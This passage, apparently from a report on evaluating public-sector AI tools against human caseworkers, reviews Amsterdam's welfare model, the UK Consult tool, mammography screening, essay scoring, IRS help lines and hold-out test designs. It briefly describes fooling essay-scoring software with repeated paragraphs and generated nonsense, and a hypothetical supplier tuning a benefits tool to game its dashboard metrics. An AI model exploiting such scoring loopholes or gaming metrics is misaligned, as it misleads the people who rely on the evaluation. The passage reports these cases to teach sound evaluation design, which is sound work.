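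That choice can leave non-Dutch applicants who need no investigation more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would flag about 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed none. The gap between 53% and 40% may reflect past prejudice, since it depends on earlier investigators' verdicts.

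Before using its welfare model on live claims, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

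Data scientists then retrained the model with different weights. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model could identify applications worth investigating better than staff could.

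The improvement disappeared in the 2023 live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not tested for and the new weights had made worse.

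Investigations probably rose because the model overestimated risk. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 90 of 800 men and 110 of 800 women, the difference would be 22%, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight even with no real bias. The city also appears to have judged the new weights on the same applications that had revealed the problem, whereas the Toronto hospital tested its repaired model on a second group of patients before relying on it.

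The sources disagree about whether caseworkers took part in the pilot. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. The city's register entry may explain the difference, because it describes staff checking each application after the model had flagged it. This check does not show whom the caseworkers would have chosen on their own, so the pilot's main weakness is the lack of an independent human baseline for the same period.

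In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. The pilot's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. Long before the pilot, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no fairness metric could have settled.

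Amsterdam then returned to using caseworkers. Their errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as the model's had in the pilot.

### Sorting consultation responses

When the British government consults the public on a policy, officials may have to read thousands of written answers and count how often each argument comes up. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, drafts a list of themes and uses a language model to assign each answer to one or more of them. In *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers.

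Six reviewers divided the answers between them, looked at the themes Consult had assigned and corrected any they disagreed with. The main metric was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer kept) with recall R (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer adds C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The average F1 over all answers was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of them.

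The order of the themes matters more to a minister than the exact counts, and it changed little. After the reviewers' corrections, themes moved by an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on which of the six questions was being analysed. But the most common theme changed in the example that Makinson and colleagues chose to show how stable the order was. Theme A led theme B by 318 to 277 in Consult's results, and B led by 329 to 250 after the corrections.

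Consult was also poor at identifying arguments that were not on its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers later realised that many of the missing themes had been in a longer list that Consult produced at the start.

This test's weakness is that nobody sorted the answers independently. A reviewer who sees plausible themes already ticked may well leave them alone, and reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each answer. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers chose identical themes 62% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.81. Makinson and colleagues treat this as a sign that Consult is about as consistent as a person. But the earlier evaluation used different answers, and the reviewers' reluctance to change what they saw probably raised Consult's 60%.

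A later test in 2025 had a better human baseline, comparing Consult with two groups of experts. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, had used the tool on its call for evidence. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult's F1 score was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The tool can agree with each group more than the groups agree with each other if the groups make different occasional errors and the tool stays close to the judgments they share.

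The announcement gives more prominence to a misleading comparison. Consult agreed with at least one of the groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This favours Consult because it had two chances to match, while each group had only one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, Consult could match at most one group on the 45% of answers where the groups differed. Its average agreement with a single group must then have been between about 60% and 69%, which is still above 55%, but by much less than 83% is. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and they also favour Consult.

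The announcement also says that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, with 22 hours of expert checking. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reports that 48,345 of its 50,114 responses came through four campaigns, including 970 based on a single template. Its experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies and regulators. The test therefore doesn't show that Consult can handle the most complicated evidence.

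Neither test had a correct answer to compare with, so both measured whether Consult sorts responses much as officials do, which is most of what the job requires. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes further tests on a few live consultations and a wider launch planned for 2027.

### Reading mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial is much larger than any of these studies, and its outcome doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each image from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

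The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due (or within two years of a woman's last one). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, a test that works like a guardrail metric. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result narrowly passed. The 12% fall was not statistically significant, and the comparison is based on only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women.

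Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, and most of the improvement came from finding more at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The rise needs careful interpretation because finding more cancers that grow too slowly to ever harm the woman also raises sensitivity. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an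 expert panel finds it reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

Developers have also updated the software since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version in the trial with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version, but did no better on interval cancers. A hospital that buys the newer version can reasonably expect results at least as good as the trial's, but nobody has shown this in a trial.

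### Scoring essays

Testing companies have compared essay-scoring software with human raters for decades. The software learns from essays that people have marked and predicts the score a person would give a new one. In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service in the United States published its criteria for deciding whether a program was good enough.

| Check | Limit |
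|---|---|
| Agreement between software and a human rater | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of agreement compared with two human raters | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between average software and human scores | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within any subgroup | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

Agreement here means both the ordinary correlation and quadratic weighted kappa, which is

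1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the differences between scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

Each criterion can detect a problem that the others miss. If two raters agree at 0.85 and the software agrees with a rater at 0.74, it passes the first check but fails the second. The third check measures any shift in the average score, because software that marks every essay slightly too low can still agree closely with people. The fourth is needed because a shift that affects only one group may not show up in the overall average. In the same year Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali found such a shift in the organisation's own program, which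 gave test-takers from mainland China higher scores than human raters did.

All four checks use essays by people who were trying to write well. In 2001 the Educational Testing Service invited specialists to fool its program, and one got the top score by repeating a few paragraphs 37 times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a generator that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. A commercial program gave one of the generated essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6. These are extremal failures, described earlier under Goodhart's law. If one essay in 1,000 were gibberish, the agreement figures would barely change, but any pupil who knew the trick could use it. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service have since trained a filter to recognise the generator's essays, but it may not catch other tricks.

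American states now use such software on a large scale while keeping some human scoring. In 2024 Texas introduced an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests, trained on about 3,000 answers that people had scored. People rescored about a quarter of the answers, including those on which the engine had low confidence. The state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. Even when software has agreed well with human scorers in a trial, individual scores still need checking. In 2025 Massachusetts had to correct about 1,400 essay scores after a fault in its contractor's AI scoring. The problem came to light when a teacher noticed wrong scores while reading her pupils' essays.

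### Driverless cars

Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, has reported one of the most favourable comparisons. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

This is Waymo's own analysis, and it compares the cars with a benchmark rate for human drivers, not with people driving the same trips. The benchmark may come from riskier roads, worse weather or older cars, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of such a large reduction. If people driving Waymo's trips would have had a quarter fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, the reduction would still be 76%. It would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times the rate for people driving those trips.

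The comparison is much less informative about deaths. The United States has recently had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even 270 million miles would normally produce only about three, too few for a reliable comparison.

### What separates the good results from the bad ones

The systems that did well mostly had the same information as the people they were compared with. A radiologist and the mammography software work from the same image, and Consult is given the same answer as an official. The Wisconsin judge, by contrast, could consider things said in court that the Public Safety Assessment score left out. A predictive tool with less information than a person may still outperform them if it uses that information better, but the Public Safety Assessment did not outperform the judge.

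Comparisons also depend on how reliable the reference answers are. In cancer screening, later diagnoses show which cancers were missed, regardless of how anyone read the original image. Amsterdam's model learned from investigators' opinions about who deserved investigation, and the city then judged it using more of those opinions. Consult and the essay programs also depend on human opinion, but their task is easier because imitating a careful reader is close to the goal. Nonsense essays are so damaging to essay scoring because a careful reader would reject them.

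It is less clear how much depends on the quality of the system itself. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently failed to use much of what it could have provided. AI did help in more limited tasks such as spotting growths during a colonoscopy. In one trial, it raised the share of patients with at least one detected growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In MASAI, the software also determined how many radiologists read each image, so part of the benefit did not depend on anyone choosing to act on its output.

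Who ran or paid for a test only partly explains its results. Consult's developers, testing companies and Waymo all had a reason to want good results and got them. But MASAI, which public bodies and a cancer charity paid for, also had favourable results, and Amsterdam published unfavourable results about a model it had built.

Even a favourable comparison may not last, because using a system can change the people it is compared with. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies found growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop. If the drop was real, a hospital that repeated its comparison would see the AI's advantage grow even if the software had not improved.

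## How can a dashboard and a parallel test be used together?

A department that has tested a tool against its caseworkers still has to monitor it, because claims, staff and software all change. A dashboard covers every claim and can update daily, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the tool. A parallel test provides that comparison, but it covers few claims, and reviewers need time to judge them.

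Suppose a tool decides 475 claims a day and normally refuses half of them. If a faulty update pushes refusals up to 60%, the dashboard will show it within a day, since chance alone would rarely move the daily rate by more than five points. But if the tool has, since its launch, wrongly refused slightly more people than caseworkers would, its refusal rate will be steady and the dashboard will look normal for years.

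### Measuring people before choosing a tool

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle for adopting a chatbot that answers questions about public benefits. (Daniel Ho also co-wrote the proposal for prospective benchmarking.) The agency first measures the number, topics and length of calls to its call centre, how satisfied callers are, and how often staff give correct advice. It then looks for a tool that would improve whatever the call centre does worst. If most callers only want to know the status of their claim, a simple online page may help more than a chatbot.

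Next, the agency pilots the chatbot with a small, representative group of users, and reviewers check a random sample of its answers. The agency keeps measuring the call centre during the pilot, because call volumes also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Some American states reported fewer calls after they introduced chatbots, but many had launched them when pandemic demand was at its peak. The agency then compares the chatbot with its staff, decides whether to adopt it, and continues to monitor it.

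Ho and colleagues found no public data on the accuracy of chatbots or call centres for two large American programmes, unemployment insurance and food assistance. They would let an agency without baseline data collect it while introducing the tool.

The comparison has to account for the mix of questions, since people may ask a chatbot different things from what they ask a person. In this invented example, the chatbot is less accurate than the person on both kinds of question but looks better overall.

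| | Staff | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on claim-status questions | 95% | 93% |
| Accuracy on eligibility questions | 80% | 75% |
| Share of questions about claim status | 40% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy if both had the staff's mix of questions | 86% | 82.2% |

This adjustment works only for differences the agency records. If people with complicated lives prefer to call, staff may get harder eligibility questions than the chatbot does.

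Ho and colleagues also warn against judging a chatbot by whether calls fall. In their example, 15,000 people have questions each month but only 10,000 call, because limited opening hours, language barriers or stigma deter the others. If the other 5,000 start using the chatbot and the callers keep calling, call volume stays the same. An agency that tracked only call volume would think the chatbot had failed, even though the agency was now reaching 50% more people.

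The new users would otherwise have had no advice. If the chatbot is wrong 15% of the time, 4,250 of them get a right answer and 750 get a wrong one. The wrong answers can do harm, for instance by discouraging someone who would have applied. An unchanged call volume could also mean that people try the chatbot, don't get the help they need and then call. To find out, the agency could print the chatbot's address on a randomly chosen half of its letters, then compare how many recipients in each group use the chatbot, call or do both.

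### The American tax help line

Ho and colleagues use the telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, as their model of good practice. In 1989 the IRS and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, agreed on a common test. Eight IRS employees posed as taxpayers and asked the help line's staff 62 different questions about tax law, in 14,876 anonymous calls. According to GAO's *Monitoring the Accuracy and Administration of IRS' 1989 Test Call Survey* (1990), staff answered correctly 62.8% of the time.

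The IRS built an expert system to help its staff, which gave them a series of questions to ask the caller and led them to an answer. The Boston office tried it at about 140 workstations in the 1990 tax season, and the office's accuracy on the test calls was 21 percentage points higher than the year before.

GAO's *TSIS Needs Further Testing* (1991) explains why this proved little. The test calls did not show whether staff had used the system properly, or at all. The system also lacked the information to answer about 62% of taxpayers' questions. Every answer was right when the system had the information and staff used it correctly, but only 43% were right when staff used it wrongly or ignored it when it could have helped. Staff also answered 23% fewer calls an hour than in the previous year.

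The most damaging evidence came from other offices. Three offices without the system improved about as much as Boston, and accuracy nationwide rose from 63% to 77%. If Boston would have matched the national improvement anyway, the system added at most seven points. The White House budget office refused the IRS $41 million to expand the project.

By 1992 accuracy had reached 88%. The managers and staff consulted for GAO's *Improvement in IRS' Telephone Assistor Accuracy* (1992) mostly credited closer management and a standard guide that led staff through the questions to ask, much as the expert system did, but this was their opinion rather than a measured effect. All 29 office heads had numerical accuracy goals by 1991, up from 13 in 1989, so some of the gain may have come from preparing staff for the kinds of questions the test callers asked. Accurate answers also took longer because staff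 spent more time establishing the details first, and LegiStorm's *A Generally Successful Filing Season in 1991* notes that callers still had difficulty getting through as a result.

In Dallas, the IRS ran a side-by-side test of another system, a searchable database of tax publications. Thirty staff used the database and 30 used paper. On real calls, the database group was right 94% of the time and the paper group 90%. On the test calls, the database group scored 76% and the paper group 86%. The evaluators trusted the real calls, while GAO trusted the test calls. If they had agreed on the main metric beforehand, they would at least have known which result counted.

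The IRS now records calls and reviews a random sample for accuracy, procedure, professionalism and timeliness. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 staff correctly answered 91.4% of tax-law questions and 89.2% of account questions. By 2025 the figures had fallen to 86.3% and 85.2%, according to the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026). The cause could be harder questions, less experienced staff or stricter reviewers, but there is no way to tell which from these percentages alone.

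The IRS's figures for phone access depend heavily on which calls it counts. Its "level of service" is roughly the share of callers who reach a person, out of those who try to. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the IRS, gives 87% for the main lines in the 2025 tax season. The *Data Book* gives 60.5% for the same lines over the whole year and 53.3% for all the agency's lines. The head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service called the headline measure "materially misleading" (CPA Practice Advisor, 2025), and the IRS replaced it in January 2026.

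Measuring accuracy alone would also miss most bad calls. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), the Treasury inspectors who audit the IRS listened to 200 randomly chosen call recordings from early 2025. They found poor service in 52, but wrong information in no more than 14. In most of the other poor-service calls, the call ended too soon, a promised transfer never happened, or the caller spent too long on hold.

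The IRS may be about to repeat the Boston mistake. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* reports that by February 2026 the IRS had given all its main telephone staff a new research tool and expected their answers to become more accurate. Staff also completed refresher training that month, according to TIGTA's report. If accuracy rises in 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the tool, the training or something else caused the rise. The IRS plans to give further features to a small group of staff first, and it could choose that group at random.

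The IRS knows even less about its chatbots. When the Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended measuring whether they resolve people's problems, the IRS replied that it already surveys users about their satisfaction and whether the chatbot helped. But a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer that is stated confidently. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), so it will face similar questions about many other tools.

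### When the dashboard and the hold-out disagree

In a hypothetical benefits department that receives 10,000 claims a month, a tool decides 9,500 and caseworkers decide a random hold-out of 500. The dashboard shows that the average decision time has fallen from 24 days to three, and that claimants appeal against 3% of decisions, down from 4%.

Each month a panel reviews the 500 held-out claims and a random 500 that the tool decided, without knowing which are which. The panel finds that caseworkers wrongly refuse 8% of all claims and the tool wrongly refuses 10%.

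Appeals could fall while wrongful refusals rise if the tool refuses any claim with a missing document and invites the claimant to reapply, whereas a caseworker would phone and ask for the document. Many people would then reapply instead of appealing, and both numbers on the dashboard would improve. If the supplier designed the tool this way to earn a bonus for speed, the supplier is gaming the metrics. The department can check for this effect by comparing how many people reapply in each group.

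At 500 claims a month, the panel needs about six and a half months to establish the difference, because the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 3,200 claims in each group. The table assumes that the panel finds a gap of exactly two points throughout.

| Months | Claims reviewed in each group | Gap in wrongful refusals, with 95% margin | Extra wrongful refusals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
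| 1 | 500 | 2 ± 3.5 points | 190 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 2 ± 2.0 points | 570 |
| 6.4 | 3,200 | 2 ± 1.4 points | 1,216 |

In any single month, luck would make this tool look at least as good as the caseworkers about one time in seven.

The department could do less harm by starting with a larger hold-out. If it held back 20% of claims, it would reach 3,200 in about seven weeks, after roughly 260 extra wrongful refusals instead of 1,200. The panel would have to review 4,000 claims a month instead of 1,000, and more claimants would wait 24 days for a decision. Once the tool had passed, the department could reduce the hold-out to 5%.

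### Rules for expanding, pausing and withdrawing

People who have spent money on a tool can usually find a reason to keep it, so the department should decide before the launch how it will respond to each possible result. If it is willing to accept up to one extra wrongful refusal per 100 claims in return for faster decisions, it could apply these rules once the panel has reviewed 3,200 claims in each group.

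| Extra wrongful refusals per 100 claims | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% range is below one | Expand the tool to another type of claim |
| The best estimate is below one, but the range reaches one or more | Keep the tool at its present scale and review more claims |
| The best estimate is one or more | Pause the tool and return its claims to caseworkers |
| The best estimate is again one or more after a repair, or the supplier has no repair within three months | Withdraw the tool |

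In the example, the best estimate is two, so the department pauses the tool despite the excellent dashboard.

Under these rules, a tool exactly as accurate as the caseworkers would qualify for expansion only about 31% of the time after 3,200 claims, and the department would pause it by mistake about 7% of the time. To give such a tool an 80% chance of qualifying, the panel would have to review about 11,500 claims in each group, which would take nearly two years at 500 a month. A department that can't wait that long needs a larger hold-out or a looser limit.

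It also needs a rule for looking at the results early. If it tested for a difference every month and acted on the first significant one, six tests at the 5% level would raise the risk of a false alarm to roughly 15%. Some medical trials stop early only if the gap is more than three times its standard error. Here that would mean a gap of more than 5.4 points after one month, or 3.1 after three.

The dashboard can have a quicker rule. If refusals jump by eight points in a day and nobody can explain why, the department can pause the tool without waiting for proof of harm, since a needless pause causes only a few days' delay.

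Pausing works only if somebody can take over the claims. A department that has kept just enough caseworkers for 500 claims a month can't decide 10,000. If the fault came with an update, the department may be able to return to the previous version. Ho and colleagues note that federal purchasing guidance encourages agencies to require suppliers to allow this when a new version falls short.

### Telling drift from harder claims

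Suppose a different tool passes the test with a wrongful refusal rate of 8%, the same as the caseworkers' rate. A year later, the panel finds that the tool's rate has risen to 12%. If the caseworkers' rate on held-out claims has also risen to 12%, the claims have probably become harder, or the panel has become stricter. If the caseworkers' rate is still 8%, the problem is probably with the tool. The law may have changed without anyone updating the software, or claimants' circumstances may no longer resemble those in its training data. This kind of gradual decline is called drift.

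The department can check the panel by slipping in some of last year's claims. If reviewers now reject decisions that they accepted then, their standard has changed.

### How people can game the test

A parallel test also becomes a target if a contract depends on it. A manager who wants the tool to pass can give it the easy claims, or remove difficult ones from its group as "unsuitable". If a tool gets ten claims in 100 wrong and the manager removes five of the ten, its error rate appears to fall from 10% to 5.3%. Random assignment prevents this if claims are assigned before anyone reads them and nobody can remove one afterwards.

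Extra or better staff can also distort the result. In Boston, the staff who tried the expert system were better educated than average, and the office changed its procedures for the test. In Philadelphia, the IRS introduced the system just as it divided its experienced staff into specialist teams, so GAO concluded that nobody could separate the two effects. These changes may have been innocent, but a supplier could deliberately distort a trial by lending people to correct the tool's output. The department should record the staff time each group uses and test the service it intends to run.

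Reviewers who see the tool's answer may defer to it. If the tool wrongly refuses ten claims in 100 and reviewers accept three of those refusals, its wrongful refusal rate appears to be 7%, lower than the caseworkers' 8%. A blind panel avoids this, but hiding the tool's name is not enough if its letters have a recognisable style.

Somebody should check the reviewers as well. Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS taxpayer phone service, and agency reports on its effectiveness, fall short* reports that inspectors re-examined 111 tax-law calls from 2018 and found that the IRS had misjudged eight.

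An organisation can also change the scoring once it has seen some results. About two weeks into the 1989 test calls, the IRS added a category of "right" answers that did not meet the agreed standard for a correct answer, and counted them in its reported accuracy rate. For example, it accepted an answer that told home sellers how soon they had to buy another home to defer the tax, but not that they also had to live in it. In March the agency reported an error rate of 30.8%, based on only 29 of the 62 questions, according to GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989). Under the agreed standard, the error rate for the whole season was 37.2%.

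The IRS argued that incomplete advice would not necessarily lead to a wrong tax return. That argument would have been reasonable before the test began, but not after two weeks of disappointing answers. Because GAO had agreed on the standard in advance, it could show exactly what had changed. Its staff also listened to 577 of the calls and scored them independently, finding 67.2% accuracy, close to the 65.8% the IRS callers had recorded for the same calls under the agreed standard.

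### Sending the tool's decisions to experts

In August 2026, Andrew Rochford, an Australian doctor who founded a technology firm, proposed a method that, unlike a hold-out, does not require people to go on deciding some cases. Tarre (2026) describes the method in *Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity*. An organisation would regularly draw a random sample of an AI system's decisions and give the cases to qualified professionals, who would judge them without seeing the system's answers. It would calculate a separate agreement score for each class of decision, such as home loans or injury claims. If the system repeatedly diverged from the professionals in one class, people would take over those decisions while the organisation looked for the cause.

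The method would suit an organisation that no longer has caseworkers, and it would not delay any applicant's decision. It could also help in disputes like the one over Australia's aged-care assessment algorithm, whose critics say there is no clear evidence that it reaches the same conclusions as a qualified assessor.

Comparing a system with experts doesn't show whether it is better than the ordinary service. Suppose a tool matches the experts on 88% of claims and the department has set a minimum of 90%. Rochford's rule would return those claims to caseworkers. If caseworkers match the experts on only 84%, decisions would get worse. A hold-out would reveal this, because the experts would also judge claims decided by caseworkers. A single agreement score also doesn't show how many errors are wrongful refusals and how many are wrongful awards.

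Rochford would also treat disagreement among the experts as a warning that the criteria are unclear or that the decision is unsuitable for automation. A department that already has a blind panel for its hold-out can check for this with little extra work. If the reviewers keep disagreeing about whether a claimant can walk 50 metres "safely and reliably", the department should clarify that rule before it blames the tool or the caseworkers.

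## How do governments use these evaluations to approve and oversee systems?

An agency can set its own rules for pausing or withdrawing a tool, but it may not want to run a test that could embarrass it. Laws, purchasing rules and courts can require such a test. Most official rules now call for some testing, but hardly any call for a human baseline, so an agency can usually comply without finding out whether its tool performs better than its staff.

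| Rule | Who tests | Human baseline required? | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21, on using AI | The federal agency | No | The agency stops using the system or grants itself a waiver |
| US memorandum M-25-22, on buying AI | The agency, with the supplier | No | Depends on the contract |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier | No | Authorities can order a withdrawal or impose fines |
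| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal department | No | The government can discipline the department internally |
| New South Wales Ombudsman's advice | The agency, with independent experts | Recommended | No penalty, because it is only advice |
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | An independent auditor | No | Fines for a missing audit, but none for a bad result |

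### Approval before launch

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" uses, in which a system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services. The agency must test the system before launch and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency designs the test and judges the results itself. Its chief AI officer can also waive these requirements but must tell the budget office.

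Under Canada's directive, departments grade systems by their likely impact, using a questionnaire they fill in and publish. Systems above the lowest of four levels need a review by outside experts, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must also test for bias, monitor results and publish information on how well the systems work. None of these duties requires them to measure how often their own officials make mistakes.

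The EU's AI Act treats software that decides eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The supplier has to test it against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. Most suppliers assess their own compliance, although national authorities can investigate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. A department buying a system should check which date applies to its supplier.

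Suppliers who choose their own metric can pick one that makes their system look good. The benefit tool in the first section was 92% accurate but refused a quarter of eligible people, and its supplier would prefer to declare the 92%. Other duties in the Act, on risks and on information for users, might force the supplier to disclose more. But writing a particular test into law would also be risky, because tests become less reliable over time. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track risks in its own safety framework before it discovered how flawed the benchmark was.

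### Buying a system

Governments buy most of their AI systems, so they can demand evidence before they pay. Under the US budget office's memorandum M-25-22, federal agencies should start choosing a supplier by testing the products on offer, on the government's own computers if possible. The contract must let the agency monitor the system regularly. In December 2025 the office issued another memorandum, M-26-04, on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy.

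Ho and colleagues consider purchasing perhaps the most promising way to make agencies evaluate AI, but they find that M-25-22 lacks a comparison with a human baseline, funding for the evaluation, and any assurance that the next administration will keep the policy. The last concern is reasonable, since M-25-21 and M-25-22 themselves replaced memoranda that the previous administration had issued as recently as 2024.

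Under older purchasing rules, federal agencies can buy software in stages, refuse delivery of anything that fails its acceptance tests, and require a supplier to submit a first example of a new product for testing. These rules don't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance, though many states have copied them. California requires an evaluation after any contract for computer services worth more than $500,000. The official form has yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and in line with the contract's other requirements. If the contract didn't mention wrongful refusals, a tool that made thousands of them could get a "yes" in every box.

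Ho and colleagues suggest giving several suppliers small trial contracts and comparing their tools with one another and with the existing service before awarding the large contract. An agency could also pay more for a tool with stronger evidence behind it, or demand a refund if the tool later does much worse than in the trial. A refund clause should allow for a small drop, since the winning tool's trial results were probably due partly to luck. It should also rely on the agency's own measurements, since a supplier that stands to lose money has an incentive to game the metric.

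### Checking systems already in use

The NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies in New South Wales, gives advice that is more demanding than any of the binding rules above. Agencies should check a system's outputs against human decisions before launch and regularly afterwards. Lawyers, preferably ones who did not help design the software, should also check that it applies the law correctly. Staff should collect false positives and false negatives and look for patterns in them. An agency can ignore this advice without breaking any rule, although the Ombudsman may later review its system.

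During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency used a machine-learning model, built with Google, to clear a backlog of claims. State auditors found that the agency had tested the model only once. The model scored each held-up claim on how likely it was to deserve approval. It could release a payment or leave the claim for a person to decide, but it couldn't refuse a claim. The head of the unemployment division said that the model had learned the eligibility rules from four million past claims and "made no mistakes".

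The auditors estimated weekly error rates from 5.5% to 26.8% over the six months the agency used the model. According to Ho and colleagues, the agency had relied on its initial tests and had no proper procedure for monitoring accuracy afterwards. The agency rejected the auditors' recommendation to keep testing, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model, which it considered necessary only after a significant change such as a new law.

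Even the worst of those weeks may have been no worse than the ordinary service. On the federal quality measure for unemployment decisions, 29% to 33% fell short, but that measure also counts procedural faults, such as a poor explanation to the claimant, so its figures can't be compared with those for the weeks in question. The agency paid a great many people faster, but no one can say whether it was more or less accurate than its staff would have been.

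### Why agencies cancel systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study for the charity Carnegie UK, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Doubts within government about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, protest or criticism from civil society in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Many cases involved more than one of these.

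Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, mostly on facial recognition. Of the other 43, agencies dropped three during development and nine after a pilot, as Amsterdam later did with its welfare-fraud model. They dropped the remaining 31 only after putting them into use. Eighteen of those 31 cancellations followed a government review or a legal challenge.

This suggests that many agencies learn too late that a system doesn't work, and often from outsiders. But the numbers probably overstate the role of outsiders. Redden and colleagues found their examples by asking experts and searching news reports and public documents, and these sources may not mention a system that an agency quietly abandoned after a bad pilot. The study also can't show what share of systems fail, because few governments publish a list of the systems they use.

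### A law built on one ratio

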